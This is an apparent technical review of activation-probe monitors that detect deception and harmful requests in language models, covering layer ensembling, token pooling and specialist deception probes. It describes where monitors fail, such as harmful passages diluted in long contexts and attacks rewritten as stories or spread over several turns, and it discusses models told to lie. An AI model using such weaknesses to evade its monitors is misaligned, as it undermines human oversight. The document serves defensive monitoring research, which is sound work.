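*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) reports much larger gains in a study of 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. The test sets include five from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. Combining layers improved AUROC by 29%, to 0.953, on the Insider Trading set and by 78%, to 0.91, on the Harm-Pressure Knowledge set.

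These percentages are almost certainly relative gains. If they were percentage points, the single-layer probe on Harm-Pressure Knowledge would have scored 0.13, and reversing its sign would have made it a good detector. Relative gains imply single-layer scores of about 0.74 and 0.51, which fits the paper's report that single-layer probes fail entirely on some kinds of deception.

Averaging equally weak layers cannot explain a rise in AUROC from 0.51 to 0.91. Those values correspond to a d′ of about 0.04 and 1.9, respectively. An increase that large would take more than 2,000 independent signals, far more than the number of layers in any of these models.

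One possible explanation is that other layers were much better than the one in the comparison. If the researchers fixed the single layer in advance, or chose it on a different kind of lie, the combination could have gained mainly by including a better layer. Choosing a better single layer would then have achieved much of the same improvement.

Unlike plain averaging, fitted weights could also reverse a layer that ranks lies and truths the wrong way round, or use one layer to cancel another's errors. Suppose a late layer detects lies with a d′ of 1 but also reacts to vocabulary, while an early layer reacts only to vocabulary and has a d′ of 0. If their errors correlate at 0.8, subtracting 0.8 times the early score from the late score raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. Averaging the two scores would lower it to 0.64.

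Such weights are fragile because they depend on the correlation staying the same. If the correlation falls to 0.2 on new data, the same subtraction gives an AUROC of 0.73, which is worse than using the late layer alone.

The third possibility is that the combination was trained on labelled examples of the target lies and the single-layer probe was not. Such labels can produce large gains without extra layers, as Yoo and Skapars found when they trained new probes on each target set.

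Nordby and colleagues attribute the success of their ensembles to directions that rotate gradually with depth. Rotation explains why a weight vector from one layer fails at another, but it does not show that separately fitted probes make different errors. The headline figures alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the other three. A builder can distinguish them by training the single-layer probe on the same labels as the combination and selecting its layer on the same validation data, so that any remaining advantage comes from combining.

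Nordby and colleagues also find that AUROC rises by about 5% for each tenfold increase in model size, so a result from a small model may understate what single-layer probes can do on a large one.

### An ablation at a strict threshold

The best evidence for using every layer comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges in which users extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 attempts by people whose attacks they had never used for training. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use.

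With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. With fewer layers, the probe always let more through.

This seems to conflict with the LayerMix comparison, where adding all the layers hurt, but the combining rules and the tests were different. A concatenated probe can learn to give a useless layer almost no weight if it has enough training data. Cunningham and colleagues seem to have had enough, since they used only about a quarter of their training set and found that more examples did not help. As for the tests, an AUROC near 0.95 may not reflect changes at a threshold as strict as 0.1%, and people trying to get past a filter produce more varied inputs than a set of paired answers contains.

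Removing a layer from a concatenated probe also removes that layer's weights, so the smaller probes in the ablation had both less information and fewer parameters. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that parameter count alone doesn't explain the difference. When they replaced the linear probe on their best layer with a small neural network of 256 hidden units, AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. A proper control for the jailbreak task would give a single-layer probe as many parameters as the all-layer probe and test it on the same attacks.

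A linear probe takes so little computation that there is no need to leave layers out to save it. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an all-layer linear probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

### Choosing and scaling the layers

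For plain averaging, three to seven layers is a sensible number. Lee and colleagues found that AUROC differed by at most 0.002 between three, five and seven layers. For concatenation, the right number depends on the amount of labelled data. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranks the layers by their individual performance, starts with the best, and adds the next only if the combined probe improves. It breaks ties in favour of combinations that are more stable and have fewer layers.

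A wider search can select layers scattered through the model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) searched for the combination of concatenated layers that best detected sycophancy, and selected nine layers in Gemma-2-2B and eleven in Gemma-2-9B. Scattered layers may complement one another, but a search over many combinations will also find some that do well by luck, so the builder should test the winning combination on data not used in the search.

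The spacing between layers should depend on how closely the labelled data resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. If the match is close, the best layers by cross-validation are a good choice, even if they are all neighbours. If it is poor, spreading the layers over the model's depth gives some protection against having picked the wrong region. Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers, at 30, 42, 55, 67, 80 and 90% of the model's depth. Fractions of depth carry over between models better than layer numbers do, because layer 24 is 86% of the way through a model with 28 layers but 71% of the way through one with 34.

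Scaling matters because activations usually get larger with depth as the layers' updates add up. In a concatenated probe, the penalty on large weights then favours later layers, whose larger activations need smaller weights to have the same effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues divide each layer's activations by their root-mean-square length over 512 training examples. Lee and colleagues rescale every coordinate separately. They also tried whitening, which also removes correlations between coordinates. This cut AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, probably by amplifying noise.

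If one layer's raw probe scores have a standard deviation of 3 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, a plain average gives the first layer three times the influence. Dividing each layer's scores by their within-class standard deviation, measured on validation data, removes this accidental weighting.

One layer is enough when the labelled data match the intended use and the layers' errors are strongly correlated. If every layer were as good as the best one in the LayerMix comparison and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of them would raise AUROC from 0.952 to at most 0.960, and recall at 1% false positives from 51% to at most 56%. Larger gains would require a signal whose errors are less correlated with those of the layers.

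## Combining scores across the tokens of a long text

A probe scores every token, so a long text yields thousands of scores even at a single layer. Unlike the signals from different layers, most of these scores may contain no evidence. For example, a user can ask for help with an attack in one sentence and surround it with a million tokens of harmless code. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the whole text. That score has to reflect such a short passage without rising every time a stray token scores high.

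### Eight pooling rules

In the table, h_t is the activation of token t, s_t = w·h_t + b is its score, and T is the number of tokens. The vectors q, v and v_k are also learned. MultiMax uses several vectors v_k, called heads, each of which can respond to a different kind of evidence.

| Rule | Score for the whole text | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | Misses evidence that the final activation does not contain |
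| Mean | (1/T) · Σ s_t | Dilutes a short bad passage |
| Maximum | max s_t | Raises more false alarms on longer texts |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of n consecutive scores | Weakens passages much shorter than n |
| Softmax | Σ a_t·s_t, where a_t = e^(s_t/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ) | Dilutes short passages in very long texts |
| Attention | Σ a_t·(v·h_t), where a_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ e^(q·h_j) | Dilutes in the same way, or gives most weight to the wrong words |
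| Exponential moving average | max m_t, where m_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1) | Smooths too little when α is large |
| MultiMax | Σ over heads of max (v_k·h_t) | Gives every head its own chance of a false alarm |

The last-token rule relies on the language model to do the pooling, since its attention layers let the final activation draw on all earlier tokens. The softmax rule gives a score between the mean and the maximum, closer to the mean when the temperature τ is high and closer to the maximum when it is low. Attention pooling uses separate vectors for a token's weight and its contribution, so a token can get a large weight even if its contribution doesn't suggest misbehavior.

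### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, and a probe's scores on harmless tokens are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A bad text differs only in one ten-token passage, where the scores are 2 higher on average.

The passage raises the mean of the whole text by 10 × 2/10,000 = 0.002. The standard deviation of that mean is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the d′ between the classes is only 0.2. At a 1% false-positive rate, thresholding the mean catches about 2% of the bad texts.

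The maximum does little better. The highest of the ten bad tokens scores about 3.5 on average, but the highest of the harmless tokens scores about 3.9. The maximum catches about 4% of the bad texts at the same false-positive rate.

A rolling mean of width 10 works much better. The window that covers the passage has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, which puts it 6.3 standard deviations above zero. The highest harmless window reaches only about 3.7. At a 1% false positive rate, this rule catches about 95% of the bad texts.

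A test on short texts would not reveal how badly the mean and the maximum do on long ones. With the same passage in a text of 100 tokens, the mean catches 37% of the bad texts and the maximum catches 36%. At a fixed threshold, the maximum also gives more false alarms as texts get longer. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on texts of 1,000 tokens gives almost 10% on texts of 10,000 tokens and nearly 100% on texts of 900,000.

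The width of the window matters too. In the example, doubling or halving it lowers the passage's score from 6.3 to 4.5 standard deviations, and a width of 40 lowers the score to 3.2, which is too low to distinguish from the noise.

Anthropic proposed the exponential moving average for long inputs, where dangerous content may be only a tiny fraction of the text. This average reduces independent noise as much as a plain average of (2 − α)/α tokens. With α = 0.5, that is three tokens, and the example passage scores about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. With α = 0.1, it is 19 tokens, and the passage scores 5.7 standard deviations above zero.

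### When neighbouring tokens share errors

Real tokens share context with their neighbours, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the error correlation is 0.5 between adjacent tokens and halves with each further step. By the formula for the effective number of signals, ten consecutive tokens are then equivalent to only 3.8 independent ones. The score of the passage's window falls from 6.3 standard deviations to 3.9, barely above the highest harmless window, and recall at 1% false positives falls from 95% to about 25%. If adjacent errors correlate at 0.9, the window's score is only 2.3, and the rolling mean misses the passage too.

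Averaging over a window, however long, can't remove an error that lasts for the whole text. For example, a probe might score every token of a legitimate discussion of computer security too high. Subtracting the text's mean score from each window's score would cancel this offset, but it would also make the detector miss texts that are bad from beginning to end.

### Pooling on short conversations

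McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the first six rules in the table. Their probes were meant to detect conversations where a model's answers could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They trained each probe at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B on about 8,000 synthetic examples of roughly 20 to 200 words, and tested it on six other datasets.

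Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences between them. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six datasets, and softmax scored slightly higher. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The two maximum rules nearly matched the best methods on one set of medical dialogues but did worse elsewhere. The researchers say this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, while a maximum picks out its single most alarming part. The mean probably also benefited from the short texts, which contained little harmless material to dilute the evidence.

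Within the synthetic data, a probe trained on one language, length, tone or style was about as accurate on the others. On the six outside datasets, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Training it further on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved its AUROC. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so all these results measure agreement with its labels, which manual checks on a sample mostly supported.

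Attention pooling failed on some handwritten test prompts. The probe rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". In another prompt, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention weights were highest on "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the prompt low-stakes. Putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a harmful request could also lower the score.

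When EleutherAI, a research group, tested attention probes on two small Gemma models, the last-token rule beat the mean on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention probes mostly performed about as well as the better of the two, and using several heads helped. Attention is therefore a reasonable default when the builder does not know where the evidence will be, provided that the monitored texts are about as long as the training texts.

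### From short training texts to a million tokens

Much longer texts produced a different ranking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the researchers trained probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made these prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories, placing harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

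They set each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The table shows the errors on long prompts.

| Probe | False alarms on harmless prompts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% |
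| Maximum of rolling attention means | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The plain attention probe raised no false alarms on long contexts but missed most attacks, although the paper describes attention probes as over-triggering on such contexts. Attention-trained weights did over-trigger when MultiMax replaced the weighted average at test time, producing false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts.

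The attention formula explains the misses, because its weights add up to 1 over the whole text and every extra token takes a share. Suppose a probe gives a ten-token passage half the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens. If the attention scores stay the same and the text grows to 900,000 tokens, the passage's share falls to about 0.1%. Its attention scores would have to rise by almost 7 to get half the weight again. A lower threshold for long texts might recover some of the missed attacks, since the probe had no false alarms, but how many can't be determined from the published error rates.

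MultiMax avoids dilution because each head keeps only its highest value, however long the text is. But that value can come from a harmless token with an extreme value. With 20 heads, MultiMax takes 20 separate maxima, which may be why false alarms rose so steeply.

The rolling-mean attention probe compromises between the two. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

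score = max over windows of Σ a_t·(v·h_t) / Σ a_t

Both sums cover only one window, so the weight of a bad passage no longer depends on the length of the text. The probe still takes a maximum over many windows, but an isolated high-scoring token usually has less effect than in MultiMax, unless it also gets most of its window's attention weight. The 1.2% false-alarm rate represents ten false alarms on 812 harmless prompts, so small differences between the better probes could easily be due to chance.

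Training an attention probe on long prompts worked at least as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better designs. Starting from an attention probe, it arrived at rules similar to MultiMax. Its final design raised false alarms on 1.7% of the long harmless prompts and missed 4.8% of the attacks. However, the search used some long prompts as feedback, so this is a weaker test of generalising from short texts.

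The choice of pooling and architecture affected test error much more than the random starting point for training did. The median weighted test error was 0.064 for the mean-pooled linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points by validation error typically lowered this error by only 0.003.

The rolling-mean attention probe fixed the length problem but still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

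### Training a probe to score unfinished text

A monitor that can stop a reply partway has to score each token before the model writes the rest. But its training labels usually describe the whole exchange. If a user and a model talk harmlessly for 1,000 tokens before the model gives dangerous instructions, those 1,000 tokens are also labeled "harmful".

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of their all-layer probe to deal with this. The first is to average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens:

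z_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

A single high token then has little effect unless its neighbours also score high. The second change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

loss = Σ a_t·L_t, where a_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_j/τ)

L_t is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at token t, and the researchers set τ to 1. Unlike softmax pooling, this rule weights the losses and does not change the scores.

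The softmax weights help, for example, when two exchanges begin with the same harmless words but only one turns harmful. Ordinary training labels the shared opening harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for harmless text. If the probe gives 1,000 opening positions in the harmful exchange a smoothed score of −3 and 20 later ones a score of +3, equal weights would put 98% of the loss weight on the opening, while the softmax weights put 11% there. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with little increase in the loss.

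The same weights make training stricter on harmless exchanges. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, as it should, because one alarm is enough to stop the whole reply. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because it would penalise the probe for confidently rating a harmless opening as harmless.

The researchers tested these changes at the 0.1% refusal rate used in their comparison of layers. The version with neither change let the most attacks through. Smoothing or weighting alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further. The combination also beat training on the highest score so far, which passes the training signal through only one position at a time. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

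The researchers cut the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the ablation covers far shorter texts than the Gemini tests. To score replies as the model writes them, they replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

### Requiring support from several windows

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that the softmax-weighted loss still lets a few alarming terms dominate. This causes false alarms in legitimate discussions of biology and chemistry, which share much of their vocabulary with dangerous requests. They keep the 16-token windows but train on the average of the eight highest window scores, so that no single window can decide the result.

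They also add a penalty for uneven scores within harmless exchanges:

penalty = Σ p_t·(z_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

Here the weight p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t/2)) is larger for more suspicious windows, and μ is the weighted average of the window scores. The penalty discourages isolated spikes. In most tests, extending the penalty to harmful exchanges made detection worse, probably because real evidence can appear in several separate places.

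The study's main measure is log-space AUROC, which concentrates on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The table gives the results, in percent, on two biological test sets combined.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Softmax-weighted loss with penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
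| Eight highest windows with penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the eight windows, and the penalty added a few points. Ordinary AUROC on Llama rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, another case in which changes at strict thresholds barely show up in that measure.

The paper's headline result is a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but it is unclear whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The paper also reports a 16.80% improvement in log-space AUROC. That figure is in percentage points, since it matches the rise from 65.35 to 82.15 on Llama.

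The reason for the improvement is also less certain than the improvement itself. The windows start one token apart, so they overlap heavily. One token with an extremely high score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it and can produce all eight of the highest window scores. The rule therefore does not guarantee evidence from separate parts of the text, and some of the gain may come from spreading the training signal over more tokens. Comparing the rule with a version that uses only non-overlapping windows would help settle this. Averaging eight windows worked better than averaging four or 16.

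On chemical test sets, the full method raised the Llama score only from 78.9 to 81.7, and scores varied by one to three points across repeated training runs. On the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where texts average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the full method improved on the softmax-weighted loss by about one point or less and sometimes scored below the best simpler rule.

A rule that does well on long code can do badly on conversations about specialist subjects. On one biological test set, made up of acceptable and prohibited conversations, the rolling-mean attention probe on Llama had a log-space AUROC of 19.6%, compared with 68.3% for the full method of He and colleagues. On the other, which mixes real attacks with ordinary chats, the two scored 93.4% and 96.0%. Harmless texts in the first set may contain the same short runs of technical terms as harmful ones, which would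 raise the maximum over ten-token windows for both.

He and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 dangerous-sounding terms, in settings such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. All the probes, including theirs, did worse on these prompts than on the main biological test sets. Their probe still raised false alarms on questions about a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

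### Choosing and running a rule

The best way to choose a method is by how much of the text the evidence is likely to cover. If the behaviour affects a whole reply, as a deceptive persona might, the mean or attention pooling is suitable. In the Gemini researchers' tests on ordinary tasks with matching training and test data, attention pooling scored slightly higher than rolling windows, with a median AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.979. A rolling window is safer when the evidence is likely to be a short passage in a long document.

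A builder who expects both kinds can keep the mean and the rolling maximum as separate signals, because they tend to fail on different texts. Meyoyan and Del Corro's two-stage probe instead jointly learns how to pool scores across tokens and how to combine layers.

Computing cost hardly limits the choice. A rolling mean needs only its last n scores. Attention might seem to require going back over the whole text at every new token, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives an update that stores two numbers per head:

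new average = old average + β·(v·h_t − old average)

where β is the new token's attention weight divided by the total weight so far. The total can only grow, so each new token with a given weight moves the average less. A probe that detects a harmful request in the first paragraph of a conversation may therefore miss the same request an hour later.

To check for this, a builder can insert the same bad passages at the start, middle and end of harmless texts of several lengths, then measure recall and false alarms at each length without changing the threshold.

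## Combining different directions, features and kinds of deception

A builder can also fit several probes to the same activations, each with its own direction. A single probe may miss some kinds of misbehavior that the other directions respond to, but if all the directions pick up the same signal, one good probe already uses it.

### Removing one direction after another

Iterative null-space projection counts the directions that carry information about a label. The researcher fits a linear probe with weight vector w, then removes from every activation the part that lies along w:

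h_new = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

Since w·h_new is always zero, the first probe now gives every text the same score. The researcher fits a second probe to the new activations, removes its direction as well, and continues until a new probe does no better than guessing. Each successful round yields one usable direction, and these directions are all perpendicular to one another.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on six models of the Qwen 2.5 family, two of them DeepSeek versions trained for reasoning. They had the models write arguments for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then used a probe on the final token to tell the two apart. Probes on the smallest models were near chance, while those on the larger ones reached 70 to 80% accuracy, and over 90% on a reasoning version. Null-space projection found about 20 directions in the 3B model and nearly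 100 in the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model. They caution that a model told to argue for a wrong answer may not be deceiving anyone in the full sense.

### Why a hundred directions need not be a hundred signals

Null-space projection can find more directions than there is evidence for. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y, with independent errors. Harmless texts average 0 on both, while bad texts average 2 on x and 6 on y. The standard deviation is 1 for x and 3 for y.

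The best linear probe computes 3x + y, with a d′ of 2.83 and an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its direction leaves the perpendicular one, 3y − x, which still has a d′ of 1.77 and an AUROC of 0.89. Although the second direction classifies well alone, its errors correlate with the first's at 0.62, and the best weighted sum of the two scores gives it a weight of zero. Averaging the two scores after rescaling them to equal spread lowers AUROC to 0.96.

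When scores follow a bell curve, a weaker signal adds nothing to a stronger one if their error correlation equals the ratio of their separations, here 1.77/2.83, or about 0.63. If both classes also scatter in the same way, the best linear probe meets this condition with every other linear score from the same activation. Extra directions can therefore help only if the first probe was a poor estimate of the best one, or if the data change.

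The count also depends on which direction the researcher removes. In the example, the class means differ by 2 on x and 6 on y. Removing the direction of that difference first leaves only 3x − y, which averages zero in both classes, so one round is enough. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. For two classes, a single well-chosen projection makes the means equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score may still have an AUROC above 0.5 afterwards, because AUROC depends on how cases rank and not on their averages.

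The 20 and 100 rounds therefore measure how slowly a series of fitted probes removes the difference between the class means. A noisy probe removes only a little of it per round, and noise is harder to avoid in larger models, whose activations have more dimensions. Boxo and colleagues counted directions without combining them, so their counts don't show whether the twentieth direction improves detection. To find out, a builder would have to add its score to the first probe's and test the sum on new texts.

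### One direction or several?

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested several accounts of how models encode deception, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Two other datasets used roleplay and answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. The probes read the final token of the reply, and on the main dataset the probe at each model's best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

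Kumar then restricted the probes to the first k principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The table gives the AUROC.

| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

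This is weaker evidence against a single deception direction than Kumar takes it to be. A linear probe on five components adds five weighted directions into one weight vector, so it still uses a single direction in the full activation space, as does the ordinary probe that scored 0.998. The results show only that deception does not lie along the direction of greatest variation, which is unsurprising because topic and wording usually change activations more than deception does.

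Shuffling the honest and deceptive labels in a permutation test shows how strong a pattern chance alone produces. In the 4B and 27B models, no set of components for any one kind of deception stood out from that baseline. Kumar concludes that the signal is spread over many features, each too weak to pass the test alone. That would fit the steady gains in the table.

Poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against a universal direction. Probes trained on one dataset often failed on another. The choice of layer doesn't explain these failures, because AUROC fell slightly in both models tested when Kumar retrained the probe on the old data at the layer that worked best for the new dataset. The remaining shortfalls were 0.336 in the 12B model and 0.425 in the 27B model. The probes also weren't simply measuring the model's uncertainty about the next token, since removing that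 factor lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

Changes of style hurt detection just as much. Kumar had the models reply in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. The probe trained on neutral replies fell to a mean AUROC of 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983. The retrained detector was still a single linear probe, so the gain came entirely from more varied data.

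It is less clear what the probes detect. In 29 to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. A probe that responded only to actual lies could not tell those replies from honest ones, so its AUROC could not exceed about 0.80 to 0.86. A score of 0.998 means the probe responds largely to the instruction. The same doubt applies to the restored 0.98.

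### Directions that cover different kinds of deception

Ying and colleagues used null-space projection in two stages to separate general directions from specialised ones. First they trained a probe on all their kinds of true and false statement together, removed its direction and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions was accurate on every kind. The researchers then removed four of these general directions and ran the procedure on each kind separately. The new directions remained accurate for the kind they came from but fell towards chance on the others.

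These specialised directions could add coverage that a general probe lacks. The angle between two weight vectors is a poor guide to whether they do. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one transferred to the other's data, while a version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations explained 98%:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

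This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Calculating Σ within each class gives the error correlation instead. The measure cannot predict transfer to an unlabelled setting, because the second probe has to be trained on labels from that setting.

The overlap can change when a developer retrains the model. In the base version of Llama-70B, before it was trained to be an assistant, probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat version they reached only 0.62. A set of probes that works for one version may therefore miss some kinds of deception in the next.

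### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, make the fullest case for specialized probes. They started from Apollo's method of contrasting instructions. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

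They therefore wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing, fake evidence and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original Apollo instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The probe that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose each specialist using the same data they then scored it on. As a check, they chose the best specialist on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. It came first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between specialists are partly real. They also generated new test sets for each kind of deception. The matching specialist beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 sets, but it ranked among the top three on only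 eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

Training on labels from the target setting helped far more than using a well-chosen specialist probe. Probes trained directly on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

The 16 specialist probes also overlapped. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Six probes with a correlation of 0.84 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of signals. These correlations pool honest and deceptive replies from all ten datasets, so the probes' errors may be somewhat less correlated. Even so, the 16 probes formed only four clusters, one of which consisted of just the probe for fake sources.

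### The price of a set of specialists

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kinds of deception it fears most and build probes for those. They also suggest combining several of these specialised probes, but did not test a combination. The obvious rule is to raise an alarm when any probe's score is high, but then every probe adds its own false alarms. Sixteen independent probes, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together flag about 15% of harmless texts.

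To bring the total false-alarm rate back to 1%, each probe needs a stricter threshold that holds its own rate to 0.06%, which lowers recall. The table shows the recall for any one kind of deception at that 1% total, assuming each specialist probe has a d′ of 3 on its own kind (an AUROC of 0.98), cannot detect the other kinds, and makes errors independently of the other probes.

| Detector | Recall |
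|---|---|
| The right specialist alone | 75% |
| Highest of 4 specialists | 58% |
| Highest of 16 specialists | 42% |
| Average of 4 specialists | 20% |
| Average of 16 specialists | 6% |

Averaging does badly here because the probes that detect nothing dilute the score of the one that does. Taking the highest score works better, but accuracy still suffers because each added probe can raise false alarms. Combined this way, 16 specialist probes that each reach an AUROC of 0.98 on their own kind of deception would only match a single universal probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on every kind. Probes that make nearly the same errors add fewer false alarms but also little coverage, so keeping one probe from each cluster is a sensible start. Learned weights are a compromise between taking the highest score and averaging.

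If the builder can tell from the setting which kind of deception to expect, they can use the probe specialized for it and avoid the recall lost by taking the highest score from several probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) proposes a gate that chooses the probe for each text. In the example, a gate that picks correctly four times out of five would give a recall of about 60%, hardly better than taking the highest of the four probes' scores.

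Moustafa and colleagues base their case for specialist probes partly on a comparison of training data. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of these, and tested them on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench. The mixture was never the best training set. Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe did match the specialists, but it had seen examples from every domain in the test. Moustafa and colleagues tested on lies unlike any in their mixture, such as a model denying that it knows how to do something dangerous.

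Specialized probes can also share a flaw. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) took eight linear probes from earlier work and tested them on cases that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience instead of truth would score the wrong answer higher. Other tests made false answers more likely than true ones, or gave the model a character with a false belief. All eight probes failed at least one test.

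The researchers then trained a single linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflicted with the instructions so that truth and obedience were no longer linked. The probe passed all three tests and performed best overall, including on 8,916 replies in which models spoke either as themselves or as characters such as a flat-earther. Natarajan and colleagues trained all of their specialists on contrasting instructions, so the specialists may well share the weakness that this probe avoids.

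The result applies to short answers about settled facts, not to concealment. The best starting point is therefore one broad probe, trained on varied data in which truth is not correlated with style or obedience. A specialized probe is worth adding if it catches cases that the broad probe misses, at the same total false-alarm rate.

### Sparse-autoencoder features as inputs

The directions so far came from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

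h ≈ c + z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + z_M·d_M

Here c is a constant vector and the z values are the features. M can range from about 16,000 to a million, but for any one token nearly all the features are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and limits the number of active features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as mentions of living rooms.

A feature probe takes the z values as input instead of h. The autoencoder computes them from h, so they cannot contain information that h lacks, and they lose some because the reconstruction is imperfect. The z values can help only by making the relevant information easier to learn, for example when labels are scarce.

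*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features improve on ordinary methods in 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Each feature probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the one of five ordinary methods with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added the feature probes to the pool and chose again. A feature probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and test AUROC fell slightly overall. The results were similar when data were scarce, classes were unequal in size or some labels were wrong.

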